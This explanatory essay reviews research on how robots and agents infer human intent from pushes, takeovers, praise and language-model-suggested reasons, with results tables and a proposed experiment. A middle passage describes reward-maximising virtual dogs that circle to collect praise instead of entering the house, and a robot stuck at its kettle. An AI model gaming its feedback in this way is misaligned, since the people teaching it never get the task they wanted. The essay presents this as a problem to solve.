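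An owner who corrects a robot's arm downwards as it carries a cup over a table may mean "lower", "closer to the table" or "do not break the cup". All three call for the same movement now but different behaviour later. Once the arm passes the edge of the table, an owner who meant "lower" wants the cup to move down towards the floor, while one who meant "closer to the table" wants it to stay beside the tabletop. If the robot next carries a steel mug, an owner who was worried about breakage won't mind how high the arm goes. Working out which level of the robot to correct doesn't reveal which meaning the owner intended, because the arm should move down in every case.

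### Pushing a robot arm

Robots that work close to people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that a push is instead evidence about how the robot should do the task.

Their robot scores a path $\xi$ by a weighted sum of features, $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. The features $\Phi$ might be how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is, and the weights $\theta$ represent how much the person cares about each. The robot has the list of features but must learn the weights:

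1. The robot plans the path $\xi_r$ that scores highest under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, the program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the same end points. It treats the bent path, $\xi_h$, as the one the person wanted.
3. The program compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the change:

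$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

4. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

A push therefore works like a comparison in which the person supplies the preferred path. Because the robot learns weights, one push can change how it does parts of the task it hasn't reached yet. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of this research, gives the example of a robot that moves closer to a second table after a person has pushed it towards the first.

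Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. They had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table or steer it away from a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They also rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other. But they didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode", although the program had only changed a weight.

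It is hard to push a jointed arm to correct one feature without changing another. Suppose a downward push raises the closeness feature by 0.3 but also tilts the cup, which lowers the uprightness feature by 0.1. If both weights start at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, they become 0.8 and 0.4. The robot now puts less weight on keeping the cup upright, which the person never intended.

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by updating only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness still rises to 0.8, but the weight on uprightness stays at 0.5. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves by accident. That person had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, and at 5.24 when every push updated all the features.

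Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm, with mixed results. When the robot started out wrong about both the height and the angle of the cup, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When it was wrong only about the height, this rule produced a more accurate weight for the angle but a less accurate one for the height. One possible reason is that an accidental tilt was sometimes larger than the intended change in height, so the program updated the angle instead of the height. In both tasks, the rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. But how hard and how long they pushed did not differ significantly.

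The researchers chose the correct weights themselves and showed participants the path they wanted, so these studies test whether a program can recover a known purpose. The program can't recover a purpose that its features leave out. In one task, the robot was supposed to keep the cup low in case it slipped and broke, but the relevant feature was the distance from the table, so the robot would have learned to carry a steel mug low as well.

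Both rules also treat each push separately. Someone who lowers the cup and then straightens it may be making one correction in two movements. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that accounts for the connections between pushes.

### Taking over from an agent

People who take the controls from an agent are often reacting to what they think it is about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses this to learn more from each intervention. In its main experiment, a person watches a simulated car and its predicted path for the next second on a screen, and takes over if the path leads to trouble.

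An ordinary imitation program would learn only what to do in the states where the person was driving. Predictive preference learning also applies the person's choice to the next few states on the path the car was about to take. For each one, it records that the person's action is better than the agent's. It then trains the agent on these preferences with a variant of direct preference optimisation, so the agent also learns what to do in dangerous places that the car never reached. It also trains the agent to imitate the person's actual actions.

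After 10,000 steps of training with a human driver, the agent succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the next best method. The person had to control the car for about 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900. In a separate test with an artificial driver, the success rate was 81% with the full method and 42% with imitation alone. All the experiments were in simulation.

The engineer has to decide how many future steps the intervention should cover, which means guessing how long the driver's intent lasts. If a driver steers left to avoid a parked lorry, steering left is probably still correct a moment later, but not once the car is alongside. Covering too few steps misses dangerous states, and covering too many records preferences the driver doesn't hold. Four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best in the driving task.

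The predicted path shows where the agent would go if it kept repeating its current action. An agent that would have braked in time can therefore appear to be about to hit the lorry, and the driver may take over to prevent a crash that would not have happened. Even when the prediction is right, the driver is objecting to the crash, which is an outcome, but the program records a preference about steering.

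### Praise and punishment as messages

People often use praise to tell a learner that it has done the right thing. Standard reinforcement learning instead treats praise as a reward to maximise, which can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 39 people train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog took one step on a three-by-three grid, and the person responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

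The researchers then added up the responses for a dog that takes three steps along the path and returns to the start through the garden. This circle earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. The direct route to the house takes four steps, so it can earn at most 4, while four circles earn 4.8 on average and the dog can keep circling. A dog that wanted only to maximise its reward would therefore avoid the house. About nine in ten participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they hadn't assumed that scoldings would put the dogs off.

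In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), another 180 people trained dogs that learned from the feedback over ten game days. Some of the dogs maximised reward. The others treated each response as a clue to the behaviour $\pi^*$ that the person was trying to teach:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*),$$

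where $h$ is the history of states, actions and feedback, and $f_i$ is the response to step $i$. Suppose that people praise correct steps nine times in ten and wrong steps one time in ten. A single praise then multiplies the odds that a step is correct by nine, and a second praise for the same step multiplies them by nine again.

People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that looked for clues went into the house consistently. The others stayed on the path collecting praise. Simulated teachers taught these dogs the whole task by giving a large reward for reaching the house and none for the steps on the way, but the human teachers didn't reduce their praise for dogs that were exploiting it.

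The circling dogs behaved like the tea-making robot that never left its boiling kettle. Treating praise as a message can prevent this, but the program still has to infer what the message means. In the 2015 experiment, some people praised only correct steps, and about as many praised any step that landed on the path, even one that led away from the house. The same praise could therefore mean "that was the right move" or "you're in the right place".

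Silence is also ambiguous because some trainers use it as a signal, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning programs that take the trainer's strategy into account. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people gave less praise as a dog improved. After it had done the task perfectly for seven days, the total feedback for the circle was no longer significantly above zero. Less praise at that stage probably means the dog no longer needs the feedback, not that it is doing worse.

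People can also use punishments and demonstrations to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the point. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, found that people perform a task differently when teaching it than when just doing it.

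### Having a language model suggest the reason

Asking people to explain every demonstration would soon become tiresome. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to suggest explanations, and asks the person only when the model is uncertain.

Suppose someone shows a robot twice how to throw away a can. The first time, the robot walks over a shirt on the floor, and the second time it goes around a drill. The instruction is the same both times and doesn't mention either object, so an unstated preference probably explains the difference. The program gives GPT-4 a description of both scenes and asks for possible reasons, with a probability $p_i$ for each. It then calculates the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when one reason is much more probable than the others.

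If the entropy over the possible reasons is below 1, the program uses the most probable one, such as "avoid electronics". Otherwise it prompts the person. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, so the program would use the first reason, while four equally probable reasons give 1.39, so it would prompt the person. GPT-4 then uses the chosen reason to select the relevant objects in the scene, and the robot learns from images that show only those objects.

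A real four-legged robot trained in this way avoided a laptop, although it had seen only the detour around the drill. This is consistent with the person wanting to avoid electronics, but also with wanting to avoid expensive or hard objects. Testing the robot with a wooden box on the floor would help tell these explanations apart.

In nine simulated cases, robots that used the suggested reason tended to do better than those that didn't, but the difference was significant in only four. GPT-4 was less certain about personal matters such as someone's favourite food, so the program asked about those. Twelve people found stating a preference less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of relevant objects. Robots trained on their answers also did better than those trained on GPT-4's best guess.

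When a robot that infers a user's preferences does the wrong thing, it may have inferred the wrong preference or planned badly with the right one. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure these errors separately. In simulated homes, a model sees three demonstrations by a user and then receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The main tests cover preferences about how to handle and store things and the order in which to do tasks.

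The table gives results for GPT-5.5, which received written records of the demonstrations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received video frames. Plan errors are the number of steps that someone would have to add, remove or replace to get the correct plan. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for handling and storage, and 36 for order.

| | GPT-5.5: handling and storage | GPT-5.5: order | Gemini: handling and storage | Gemini: order |
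|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the preference without demonstrations | 82% | 19% | 32% | 14% |
| Named the preference with demonstrations | 92% | 78% | 63% | 52% |
| Plan errors when planning directly | 6.1 | 21.9 | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| Plan errors when naming the preference first | 2.4 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Plan errors with the correct preference supplied | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Having the model name the preference before planning roughly halved the errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring the preference. This is clearly true for handling and storage, where GPT-5.5 made almost no errors once it had the correct preference. It is less clear for order, where GPT-5.5 made 12.5 errors after naming the preference itself and still made 9.8 when the researchers supplied the correct one.

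GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the handling and storage preferences without any demonstrations from the user, so most of its success came from general patterns in what people like. Those patterns may not help a user with unusual habits. Demonstrations made a much bigger difference for the order of tasks, raising the model's score from 19% to 78%.

### Is there a settled reason to find?

These methods assume that the person already has a reason and that the program has to find it. Xu and colleagues cite psychologists, including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, for the idea that people construct or reveal their preferences when they choose. The difference matters to an engineer because a program can't find a preference that the person hasn't formed yet. For example, the owner who pushed the arm down may have had no view about steel mugs until somebody asked.

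These experiments can't settle the question, because in most of them the researchers supplied the intent. Losey and colleagues showed people the correct path, Ho and colleagues told them what to teach the dogs, and Xu and colleagues gave each simulated user a preference. The participants in Peng and colleagues' study did state their own preferences, but only after reading background stories, such as one about having guests to dinner. The researchers then tested the robots against the participants' own lists of relevant objects. Good results show that the participants were consistent within a session, but they could have formed their preferences while reading the stories.

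Some evidence suggests that questions can influence the answers people give. The wording of a comparison question can shift people's choices slightly, and people drinking from an awkward cup were more willing to accept a new description of what they were doing. But a leading question can also distort someone's account of a preference they already had.

An experimenter could test whether people already have a settled reason when they correct a robot or form one when asked. People would first correct a robot that carries a china cup too high. The experimenter would then ask some of them "Were you worried that it would break?", ask others "Was it blocking your view?", and ask the rest nothing. Everyone would then supervise the robot as it carried a steel mug at the same height. If people's reasons were already settled, the three groups should push the mug down equally often. If people form their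 reasons in response to the question, those asked about breakage should push it down less often than those asked about the view.

If people have settled reasons for their feedback before they are asked, the engineer should ask "why" early, repeat the question to average out mistakes, and use the answer to interpret earlier feedback. Suggestions from a language model would save time and do little harm, because people would reject the wrong ones. If people form their reasons while answering, they may adopt a suggested reason as their own, and repeating the question may make them more committed to it. The engineer should then ask an open question before suggesting anything, show people what their answer would lead to, and let them change their minds. The engineer also shouldn't use the answer to reinterpret earlier feedback, since the person may not have had that reason when they gave it.

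The better approach probably depends on the preference. Most owners already know they don't want the cup to break, so it makes sense to ask whether that was why they pushed the robot. Few will have a settled view on whether the robot should carry the cup 10 or 20 centimetres above the table, so it could start at a sensible height and let the owner adjust it.
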